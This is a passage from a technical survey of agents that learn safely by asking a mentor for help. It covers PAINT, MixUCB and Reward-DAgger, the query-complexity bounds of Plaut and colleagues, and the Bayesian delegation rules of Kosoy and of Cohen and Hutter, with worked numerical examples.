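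The trained AGSA agent still failed in 60% of tests, with a higher safety cost per episode than RLIF or failure detection. It may have driven further and so met more hazards. Xue and colleagues also compare AGSA with GAIL, an imitation method that caused a safety cost of 25,900 over 2 million steps of exploring alone. AGSA took only 20,000 steps, so cost per hundred steps is a fairer comparison. That cost was about 1.3 for GAIL and 0.26 for AGSA, about a fivefold reduction.

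The students found AGSA much less demanding than PVP. They rated the concentration it required at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP. Sessions lasted at most half an hour, which is about when Mackworth's observers began to miss signals. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when people supervise for a whole working day.

The theory adds little reassurance about safety. Xue and colleagues prove that the agent and person together perform at most $2\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$ worse than the better of the two, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the permitted loss is 200, which is twice the highest possible total if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

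Both driving studies test EnsembleDAgger and PVP. With a neural network as the expert, their agents succeeded in about 60% of tests, but with inexperienced students and a delayed connection, the rates were 0% and 17%, respectively. The studies also differ in other ways, including how they train the agent, but the size of the drop is still a reason to distrust intervention rates measured with simulated experts.

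A person's skill can also affect when a call for help is useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a policy for when to call for help, using records of how helpful past interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone. In live missions with people, the policy reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

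### PAINT learns to recognise a trap

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, study robots that can get into states they can't leave by themselves, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still get back to its starting states. If that probability falls below 50%, the agent calls a person, who resets it and labels some of its recent states as reversible or irreversible.

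The person doesn't have to label every state, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible until the reset. The labels for a whole run therefore depend only on where the first irreversible state is, which a binary search can find.

Suppose a delivery robot fell down the stairs at step 700 of a 1,000-step run. The program first sends a query about step 500. The answer is "reversible", so the fall came later. The answer for step 750 is "irreversible", so the fall came between those two steps. Each answer halves the remaining interval. A run of 1,000 steps has 1,001 possible results, including no fall, and ten answers can distinguish $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so ten are always enough. A run of 100,000 steps needs at most 17.

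The agent uses the labels both to call for help and to learn to avoid traps. If an action leads into an irreversible state, the agent receives a reward below the environment's minimum from then on.

In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 steps, while two earlier safety methods used a label for every step. In the more realistic tasks, it needed 80 resets for a robot that moves a mug around a table and 124 for one that inserts a peg, or about one reset per 25,000 steps. It used roughly 13 labels per reset in the mug task and 17 in the peg task.

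The saving depends on accurate answers. If the person wrongly calls step 500 irreversible, the search skips all later steps, and 200 harmless states get the wrong label. Xie and colleagues took the labels in their experiments from simulators, so they did not test how often people make such errors. The method also works only for conditions that persist. A robot may approach a stairwell and move away many times in one run, and a binary search can't find all those near misses.

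PAINT calls for help only after the agent has entered a trap, so no one has to watch it constantly. This works when a person can undo the mistake, for example by putting a mug back on the table, but it can't prevent a catastrophe. In some tasks, the agent acts at random for a while after calling for help, to collect more examples of irreversible states. This helped learning significantly in the maze task, but a real robot that had fallen down the stairs could do further damage by moving at random.

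### Waiting for signs of failure

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a newer rule with a similar limit. A general-purpose model estimates from camera images how much of a task the robot has finished. The robot calls for help if this estimate drops clearly within 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225 steps. The designers set these numbers once, in simulation, and kept them for all the later training tasks.

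In four simulated tasks, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it left alone. But the rule made its calls later when it had to be more accurate. When the required accuracy was 80%, the average call in a failed run came about a fifth of the way through the permitted time. When it was 95%, the average call came between 30% and 45% of the way through.

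In tests with human operators and a real robot arm, the final success rate with Li and colleagues' rule was higher than with ThriftyDAgger in three of four tasks and slightly lower in the fourth. ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is poorly suited to high-risk settings because it reacts only after something has started to go wrong. For errors that are easy to fix, such as dropping a block, a late but accurate request for help may be the better choice.

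### MixUCB asks when the possible loss is large

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) provides a rule with a guarantee for each action the agent takes alone. The rule applies to *contextual bandits*, in which the agent sees a situation, picks an action, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated situation. For example, a feeding robot sees a piece of food and picks one of six ways to skewer it.

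The algorithm keeps a set $E_t$ of all reward functions that are compatible with the data so far. It picks the action $a_t$ with the highest possible reward in the present situation $x_t$, and asks the expert to act instead if

$$\max_{f\in E_t}f(x_t,a_t)-\min_{f\in E_t}f(x_t,a_t)\ \ge\ \Delta$$

Suppose the robot's preferred way to skewer a grape could succeed anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time. The difference is 0.5, which exceeds $\Delta=0.3$, so the robot asks for help. If more data narrows the range to 65–90%, it acts alone. No other method can succeed more than 90% of the time, because the robot chose the one with the highest upper limit. Its choice is therefore at most 25 percentage points worse than the best one. In general, an action the robot takes alone is at most $\Delta$ worse than the best one, provided the true reward function is in the set.

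The agent learns from outcomes by fitting its predictions to the rewards it observes. It learns from the expert by assuming that experts choose better actions more often, so each choice is evidence about the rewards. It keeps only the reward functions that fit both kinds of data. The guarantees hold even if the agent never sees the result of the expert's action, as when a doctor takes over a patient. But the agent must see the action, or it might learn nothing from a query and keep asking the same thing forever.

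For rewards that depend linearly on $d$ features, Su and colleagues prove that the number of queries $Q$ satisfies

$$Q\le\frac{10\,\beta_T\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\beta_T$ measures the size of the confidence sets and grows at most in proportion to $d\log T$ over $T$ rounds. Halving the permitted loss therefore quadruples the bound on queries. With a fixed $\Delta$, the bound hardly grows as the run gets longer.

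Regret also depends on the expert's mistakes. Let $c$ be the average reward lost when the expert acts. Su and colleagues recommend a threshold of order $(d^2c/T)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of at most order $(c\,d^2\,T^2)^{1/3}$. This threshold shrinks in longer runs, so the bound on queries grows roughly with $T^{2/3}$, the same rate as in the paid-observation problem of Krueger and colleagues. The regret bound matches that of LinUCB, a standard algorithm that never asks for help, only if $c$ is at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, so matching it in a longer run requires a better expert.

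In a synthetic test, the agent stopped asking the expert for help after about 100 rounds when it saw only the expert's choices, and after fewer than 30 when it also saw the outcomes. On data about food, heart disease and medical images, the versions that learned from the expert's choices generally did better than LinUCB. All the experts were simulated, and in the two medical tasks they always gave the correct label.

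The thresholds in these three tasks were 0.5 or 0.625, for rewards between 0 and 1. Even if its assumptions held, the guarantee would allow the agent to take an action with a 40% success rate in the medical tasks when another was certain to succeed. The assumption of linear rewards also failed badly on the medical images, where using a linear predictor of rewards produced only a tenth of the reward obtained with a linear classifier, so the good results there support learning from experts but not the safety guarantee.

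### Harm before the first call

A rule that learns from failures first needs examples to learn from. ThriftyDAgger collects its first states from unsupervised runs, before it has any thresholds, and Hoque and colleagues exclude failures in those runs when they compare interventions. PAINT has no labelled states until the first reset. Xie and colleagues warn that if the agent first meets a trap late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a reversible state and considerably delay the call for help. Li and colleagues' rule needs no training of its own, but it can't trigger a call until it has 75 progress estimates.

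AIM starts with two runs supervised by the expert, which protects the agent while the rule has no data. Cai and colleagues started every method they compared this way, so their results don't show how much harm the supervised runs prevent. Xue and colleagues report AGSA's total safety cost over all of training, but they don't separate out the part from before the agent's first call for help.

MixUCB asks for help most often at the beginning, because an untried action has a wide range of possible rewards. Asking early is the safer default for an agent with no prior knowledge, but MixUCB can learn this way because one bad choice doesn't affect the next situation.

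## How many questions safe learning requires

MixUCB limits the reward an agent can lose with each action it takes alone. When mistakes can be catastrophic, a designer needs to limit the total risk over a run, because small risks add up. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how many queries an agent needs to keep that total low.

### The chance of getting through a whole run

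In their model, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ at each of $T$ steps. It either picks an action or queries a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action $a$ has a payoff $\mu_t(x_t,a)$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

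$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t)$$

where $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. If the mentor would get through with a probability of 99% and the agent with 96%, the regret is 0.03.

Plaut and colleagues want total regret to go to zero as runs get longer, whereas the usual goal is for average regret per step to go to zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because it can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely one was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

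### Using one answer in similar situations

Exact repeats are rare, so the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this at a limited cost, and call the assumption *local generalization*. For some constant $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,m(x))-\mu_t(x,m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.1 per metre and the mentor brakes when the robot is 3 metres from the stairwell. Braking at 3.2 metres adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk, even if the mentor would do something else at that distance.

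The corridor robot of SafeOpt-style methods relied on a similar limit on how fast safety can change, but it had to measure the safety of each place. This agent copies the mentor's actions without measuring anything. If the mentor always picks the safest action, smooth payoffs are enough to guarantee local generalization, with a constant twice the smoothness constant.

The distance depends on how a designer encodes a situation in numbers. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of X-ray spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the assumption, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know how far the present situation is from earlier ones, but not $L$ or the encoding itself.

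Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, a single departure from the mentor's behaviour could make catastrophe certain, and Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can't avoid every such departure if the share of steps on which it queries the mentor shrinks to zero.

### When the mentor's behaviour has no pattern

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor goes to zero as runs get longer, worst-case regret goes to 1. In some environments, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

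In their construction, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions. They cut the line into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is right. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is safe at both ends of the section and becomes riskier towards the middle, as fast as $L$ permits. Since both actions are safe at the boundaries, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

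A simplified calculation shows why too few queries are fatal. Suppose the agent has $g$ queries and the line has $2g$ sections. At least half of the sections never receive a query. If the situations are spread evenly, half of the $T$ steps fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong about half the time, which makes $T/4$ wrong actions. With $L=1$, the risk of a wrong action is $1/(4g)$ in the middle of a section and $1/(8g)$ on average. The agent's chance of survival is then about

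$$e^{-T/(32g)}$$

For a run of a million steps, this gives the following.

| Queries | Share of steps | Agent's chance of survival | Mentor's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 73% | 100% |

In this formula, the chance of survival depends only on the share of steps with a query. An agent that queries on 1% of steps has a 4% chance of surviving, however long the run is. If the share is smaller in longer runs, the chance of survival is too.

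The full proof uses a number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each section would be so narrow that the wrong action would be almost harmless, and an agent that always guessed wrong would still survive about 78% of the time. The theorem holds even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

### Mentors whose behaviour can be learned

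Real mentors don't choose actions at random. The agent can do much better if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two standard ways.

The *Littlestone dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force the best learner to make, if the opponent picks the situations and the learner hears the right answer after every prediction. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of situations on which policies in the class can produce every combination of the two actions.

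Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the stairwell is closer than some unknown distance. Policies of this form have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can brake at one distance, such as 3 metres, and drive on at a shorter one, such as 1 metre. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an opponent can always test the learner at the midpoint of the range in which the braking distance might still lie, where either prediction can be wrong.

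*Smooth* inputs prevent this. The opponent can then choose only a probability distribution over situations, and the probability of any region can be at most $1/\sigma$ times its share of the space. With $\sigma=0.1$, a region that makes up 1% of the space comes up at most 10% of the time, so the opponent can't keep aiming at one point.

An agent can learn safely with a vanishing share of queries if the mentor's class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. The coin-toss mentor meets neither condition, because the VC dimension of its class equals the number of sections, which has no upper limit.

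### A mentor who brakes at one fixed point

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for a mentor whose behaviour changes only a few times along a line. It does not assume smoothness, and its bound has no hidden constants. Suppose the robot's position is a number between 0 and 1, and the mentor brakes below some unknown point and drives on above it. Let $L$ be 1 and the run last a million steps.

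The robot divides the line into 10,000 buckets. It queries the mentor the first time it enters a bucket and repeats the answer there. When it has used a bucket 100 times, it splits the bucket in half. One half already contains an answer, so the robot queries again only when it first enters the other half.

Only the bucket that contains the braking point can lead to mistakes. Before this bucket is first split, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, which is $L$ times the bucket's width, and the robot can make at most 100 mistakes, so they add at most 0.01 in total. This maximum halves with each split, to 0.005, then 0.0025, and so on, so the total added risk stays below 0.02.

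The robot starts with about 10,000 buckets and creates at most 20,000 more by splitting, so it makes at most about 30,000 queries, or 3% of steps. If it started with twice as many buckets and split them after 50 uses, the limit on queries would double and the limit on added risk would fall to a quarter.

### An algorithm for more complicated situations

When $n$ numbers describe a situation, the robot can't just look for one braking point. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* combines a learned predictor with a distance test.

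1. The agent gives every policy in the known class a weight. If the class is infinite, it uses a finite selection that approximates the class closely.
2. In each situation, it proposes an action at random, with probabilities given by the total weight of the policies that favour each action.
3. It looks for the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none within a distance of $\varepsilon$, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
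4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. Whatever the distance, it also queries at random with probability $k/T$ at each step. It then divides the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by about 2.7.

On the first step, the agent has no stored answers, so it has to query. This keeps it from choosing blindly between the two doors of "Heaven or Hell".

The random queries limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's behaviour. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension $d$, a good predictor makes at most about $d$ mistakes on the steps where it gets feedback. Those steps are a random sample of $k$ out of $T$, so it makes at most about $d\,T/k$ mistakes over the whole run.

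The distance test limits what each mistake costs. The agent acts alone only if the mentor took the same action at a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, so by local generalization the added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$. The difference between the two products in the regret formula can't exceed the sum of these added risks, which gives

$$R_T\ \lesssim\ L\,\varepsilon\,d\,\frac{T}{k}$$

The distance test also uses queries. The agent needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^n$ stored answers per action to have one within $\varepsilon$ of every point in a space of ordinary size. If the mentor's answer differs from the proposed action, the agent still has no nearby answer for that action. This happens only when the predictor is wrong, so it adds at most about $d\,T/k$ queries.

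### The bounds for a million steps

Plaut and colleagues set $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$. The number of queries is then at most of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the regret at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds have the following values.

| Numbers describing a situation ($n$) | Bound on queries | Bound on regret |
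|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 0.93 |

With one dimension, the agent queries the mentor on about 3% of steps and is at most about 3 percentage points more likely than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. With ten dimensions, it queries on more than half of the steps, and the bound still allows it to be 53 points more likely to cause one. If each answer takes ten seconds, the mentor spends about 88 hours answering in the first case and almost 1,500 in the second.

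The number of points needed to cover a space grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten points can cover a line of length 1 at intervals of 0.1, but a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion points at the same spacing. Bringing the ten-dimensional bound on regret down to 0.03 would take a run of $10^{33}$ steps.

The algorithm in the 2024 paper balances queries against regret differently. In one dimension, its bounds for a million steps are 100,000 queries and a regret of 0.01, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

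These upper bounds show how the requirements grow, not how many queries a particular robot would need. An agent could need far fewer if the situations it meets fill only a small part of the space. But the table also leaves out terms that would raise the bounds. In the smooth case, the regret bound contains a factor of at least $d\log T$. With $d=1$ and the natural logarithm, that factor is about 14, which raises the one-dimensional bound from 0.03 to 0.44. The ten-dimensional bound rises above 1, so it rules out nothing.

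Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as becoming self-sufficient, in the sense that it queries the mentor on a smaller share of steps in longer runs. Within a single run, queries from the distance test become rarer as the agent stores more answers, but random queries continue at the same rate until the last step, so a mentor has to be available throughout. In one dimension, a designer who planned for 100 million steps instead of one million could set that rate at 1% instead of 3%, but the mentor would answer about a million queries instead of 32,000.

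The agent also has to know the length of the run in advance to set $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Plaut and colleagues mention a standard workaround, which is to restart the algorithm with double the length each time the old length runs out. That works for average losses, but it can't make the total risk of catastrophe go to zero, because an agent that doesn't know how long it will run takes the same risks in the first thousand steps whether the run lasts a million steps or a billion.

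### How much safety another query buys

A designer doesn't have to use the values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ in the theorem. Suppose they allow about $k$ random queries and about $k$ for the distance test. The distance test can then use a threshold of $\varepsilon=k^{-1/n}$, and the regret bound becomes, without constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{T}{k}\times k^{-1/n}=T\,k^{-(1+1/n)}$$

Doubling $k$ therefore divides the bound by $2^{1+1/n}$, which is 4 in one dimension and about 2.1 in ten. The extra random queries halve the number of mistakes in any dimension. The extra distance queries halve the loss from each mistake in one dimension, but reduce it by only about 7% in ten.

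With $k=32{,}000$ in one dimension, the bound is 0.001 instead of the theorem's 0.03. The theorem's threshold is looser than necessary there, because covering the line at that threshold takes only about 1,000 answers. In ten dimensions, the same change lowers the bound only from 0.53 to 0.50.

A one-dimensional agent needs a $k$ of about 10,000 to get the bound down to 0.01 in a million steps. A ten-dimensional agent would need almost 19 million, which is more queries than there are steps. Even at $k=T$, its bound is 0.25, which is clearly too pessimistic because an agent that queries at every step and follows every answer has no regret.

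Better starting information could change these numbers more than additional questions would. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded data before it starts, so that it wouldn't have to ask questions covering the whole space.

### Decision processes with traps

So far, the agent's actions have not affected which situations come next, but a robot's wrong turn can lead it into a trap. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent now has to earn reward as well as survive. Its regret is the reward the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start, minus the reward the agent earns. If a robot falls into a shaft on its first step, its regret therefore includes all the reward it misses afterwards.

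The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

- A learner that hears the right answer at every step becomes one that asks at random on a share $k/T$ of steps. Its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of $T/k$.
- Adding the distance test turns that learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
- Any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this sense also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. The bound on lost reward is $T+1$ times the bound on total added risk.

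The reduction requires a safety guarantee that covers every environment satisfying the assumptions. A robot that stands still forever may be perfectly safe in some of these environments and earn nothing, but it is not a counterexample to the last step, because standing still is fatal in others.

The agent never observes payoffs, so they cannot affect its behaviour, and the bound on added risk holds for all permitted payoff functions at once. In the proof, Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving into particular sets of states. If the total loss is small, then at every step the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any good set of states. Over $T$ steps, the reward it misses by being in worse states is at most $T$ times the small difference in probability. A further term covers the reward it loses by choosing different actions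 from the mentor in the same states.

The resulting bounds on queries and on lost reward are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. If the highest possible reward is 1 per step, then over a million steps an agent loses at most about 32,000 in reward in one dimension and about 534,000 in ten dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees for agents with mentors, including Kosoy's for a Bayesian agent, assumed a finite number.

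Local generalization is a much stronger assumption here than in the earlier model. It now requires that the mentor's action at $x'$, taken at $x$, gives nearly the same next-state probabilities as the mentor's action at $x$. Suppose a pillar stands in the robot's way, and the mentor goes left from one spot and right from another a centimetre away. Both routes are safe, so the assumption would hold if only catastrophes counted. But the routes lead to different places, so the next-state probabilities don't match at all, however close the spots are. The encoding would have to place the spots far apart, even though the robot would do equally well with either action.

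Smoothness is also harder to satisfy when a robot moves in small steps. If its next position is certain to lie within a strip covering 1% of the corridor, $\sigma$ is at most about 0.01, so the $1/\sigma$ term in the bound is at least about 100. A class with a finite Littlestone dimension avoids this term, but the dimension is infinite even when the only unknown is a braking distance.

### If the distance, the policies or the mentor are wrong

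The theorem requires a perfect measure of distance. In the one-dimensional example, the agent makes about 32 mistakes in a million steps, and each adds at most 0.001 to the risk. But an error in the measure could make a situation look familiar when the nearest relevant answer is really 0.5 away. With $L=1$, a single mistake there can add 0.5 to the risk, about 16 times the most that all the others can add together. Plaut and colleagues compare measuring this distance to recognising inputs unlike the training data, which they describe as a major open problem.

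The known class must also contain the mentor's policy, or the predictor may never stop making mistakes. Suppose the best policy in the class still differs from the mentor on 1% of steps, and the distance test does not flag those steps. That makes 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. If each mistake added the full 0.001 to the risk, the chance of survival would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%.

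A designer could choose a very broad class to ensure it includes the mentor, but this slows learning and enlarges the calculation. In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, the number of policies to track over a million steps in one dimension can reach about $410{,}000^d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, or about $7\times10^{16}$ when $d=3$. They do not consider the later algorithm ready for practical use either, partly because this calculation is so large.

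The agent is only about as safe as the mentor. For a 99% chance of getting through a million steps safely, the mentor's risk would have to be about one in a hundred million per step. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists for it.

The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, giving the same answer whenever the same situation comes up. People don't always do this. Many of the physicians and students in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment changed their answers after seeing an AI system's advice.

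*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes the assumption that an agent should copy the expert's answers. The agent incurs a penalty for each query and learns how to correct the answer it receives. The regret bound includes the errors the agent makes while learning these corrections. Allowing such errors is reasonable when the agent can recover from them, but an error at the edge of a stairwell might destroy it.

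### Abstaining when there is no mentor

An agent without a mentor can still learn safely to some extent if it can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut study an agent that already has a policy for familiar situations. In each new situation, it either follows that policy (*commits*) or *abstains*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

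The most familiar situation is at the origin, where committing earns a positive reward, and a situation's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Committing in a situation at a distance of 100 could therefore be as good as in any other, or could bring a reward of almost $-100L$.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can have infinite expected regret if it always commits on the first step, as standard algorithms do when they try every option once. This happens if very unfamiliar situations are so common that the average distance from the origin is infinite, and the reward for committing is $1-L$ times the distance. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first doesn't help, because the first attempt afterwards is just as risky.

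Caution doesn't always help either. If every situation lies at distance $T$ from the origin, committing might earn 1 each time or lose $LT-1$ each time. Committing even once in the bad case loses an amount proportional to the length of the run, and never committing in the good case forgoes an amount proportional to it, so no algorithm can do well in both cases.

Between these extremes, learning is possible. The algorithm in the paper draws a trusted region with a radius of $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show, with a margin for error, that committing there loses reward. For situations drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per step goes to zero in longer runs. The regret is at most of order

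$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr(\text{distance}\ge\ln T)$$

The second term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside the region. For a million steps, the region's radius is about 13.8. About 4.6% of situations lie outside it if they follow a Cauchy distribution, which has so many extreme values that the average distance is infinite. If committing would have earned 1 in every situation, the agent misses a reward of about 46,000 out of a possible million.

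In one dimension, the first term is 10,000 without the logarithms and about 1.9 million with them. An agent that always abstained could miss at most a million, so the bound is useless at this length. Even without the remaining constants, the bound falls below the most that agent could miss only in runs of more than about 25 million steps.

The algorithm did better in small simulations than this bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran it for up to 500,000 steps on one-dimensional inputs, ten times for each setting. When extreme inputs were common and committing on them was heavily penalized, a standard algorithm that ignored distance when exploring had enormous losses, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. When extreme inputs were rare, the standard algorithm also did well.

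Inside the trusted region, the cautious agent still learns by trial and error. With $L=1$, it could lose about 13.8 on its first attempt in a cube near the edge. That loss is small compared with a million steps of reward, but a designer might still consider it unacceptable. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, since any fixed loss becomes negligible if the run is long enough. The agent's choice also never affects the next situation, so the model has no trap states. They also assume that abstaining is always safe.

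## Bayesian agents that hand control to a mentor

The theorems on asking for help rely on a measure of how similar two situations are. A *Bayesian* agent doesn't need one. It keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment, weights each by its probability, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It can then ask for help whenever hypotheses with enough weight differ on whether an action is dangerous.

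### Learning about a danger without touching it

After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that observation. It then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose a delivery robot gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the landing beside the stairwell is dry and that it is wet. If the landing is dry, the mentor crosses it half the time and takes a detour otherwise. If it is wet, the mentor always takes the detour. The robot asks the mentor, who takes the detour. The detour had a probability of 1/2 under the dry hypothesis and 1 under the wet one, so the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. A second detour makes them 1/5 and 4/5. If the mentor ever crosses, the weight of the wet hypothesis drops to zero. In each case the robot learns about the landing without driving onto it.

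If both hypotheses make the same predictions about the rest of the building, even a million uneventful trips there won't change the weight the agent gives each one. The neural network ensembles in ActSafe and SOOPER don't provide this guarantee.

An agent that keeps a list of hypotheses won't necessarily ask its mentor for help. If it maximises expected reward, it might cross a landing that is 99% likely to be dry if the shortcut saved enough time. It needs a stricter rule for when to act without the mentor.

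### Kosoy's rule for delegating

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives such a rule for an agent with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment behaves and how the mentor behaves in it. The environment has finitely many states and actions, may contain traps, and never resets.

The mentor must never take an action that lowers what the agent can earn in the long run, as entering a trap would. In every state, the mentor must also take one of the best long-run actions with probability greater than some number $\varepsilon$. Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* had already replaced an earlier, much stronger condition, which required the best action to be the mentor's most likely choice.

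The algorithm works as follows.

1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by the weights. For a fixed number of steps, it follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under *every* hypothesis left on the list. If so, it acts. Otherwise it queries the mentor, who acts instead.
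3. It updates the weights, using the new state and any action the mentor took.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The robot therefore won't cross the landing while the wet hypothesis is on its list. If the mentor crosses once, the robot drops that hypothesis and can cross alone. If the mentor keeps taking the detour and $\eta$ is 1%, the dry hypothesis falls below the threshold after seven detours, and the robot stops asking.

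Without the fourth step, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could keep the agent asking. But the agent may also drop the true hypothesis by bad luck, and then it may walk into a trap. Kosoy's proof limits the chance of this to $\eta(N-1)$, averaged over the hypotheses. The proof also limits the number of queries. Each query is expected to yield at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and the agent starts with only a limited amount of uncertainty to remove. The expected number of queries is therefore at most of order

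$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

With ten hypotheses, a mentor who acts optimally one time in ten, and a threshold of 1%, the agent makes at most about 2,300 queries, ignoring constants, and has at most a 9% chance of dropping the true hypothesis. A threshold of 0.1% lowers the limit on that chance tenfold, to 0.9%, but raises the limit on queries tenfold, to about 23,000.

### What the bound promises

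Kosoy measures regret from the first step, against the best possible policy, not just the mentor's. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ in effect plans about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. With suitable settings, regret as a share of the highest possible reward is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and with high probability the number of queries is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the planning horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the bound on regret to a tenth and raises the number of queries tenfold.

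That number covers the whole infinite run, so the mentor can expect the queries to end, though nobody can tell which query will be the last. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance, because the threshold and the length of each stretch depend on it.

The full formula contains the number of hypotheses raised to the power 3/2. With ten hypotheses, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on regret falls below 100% only for horizons longer than about 32 million steps, even if we ignore the remaining constants. As with the bounds in the previous section, a real agent might do far better than this bound.

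The agent can outperform its mentor because it needs the mentor only to show which actions are safe, and it observes the rewards for itself. If a mentor takes the best route one time in ten and wanders the rest of the time, the agent can learn to take the best route every time. Kosoy's extreme case is an environment in which every action is safe. A mentor who acts at random then meets both conditions, but an agent that always delegated would never do better than the mentor.

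### Planning for the worst of the likely cases

Few designers could cover every possibility for an office building with ten hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses, which can include every environment that a program could simulate. The environment's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far, and no state has to recur.

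Their agent ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps the most probable ones until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total weight. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses. Values again lie between 0 and 1. A robot choosing between a shortcut and a detour might have these four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of shortcut | Value of detour |
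|---|---|---|---|
| All floors are dry | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The shortcut is damp | 25% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The shortcut is slippery | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both routes are slippery | 5% | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta=80\%$, the robot keeps the first two hypotheses. The shortcut is worth at least 0.8 and the detour at least 0.6, so it takes the shortcut. With $\beta=90\%$, it also keeps the third hypothesis. The worst-case value is then 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the detour, so it takes the detour. With $\beta=99\%$, it keeps all four, and both routes have a worst-case value of zero. The agent defers to the mentor whenever no policy has a worst-case value above zero.

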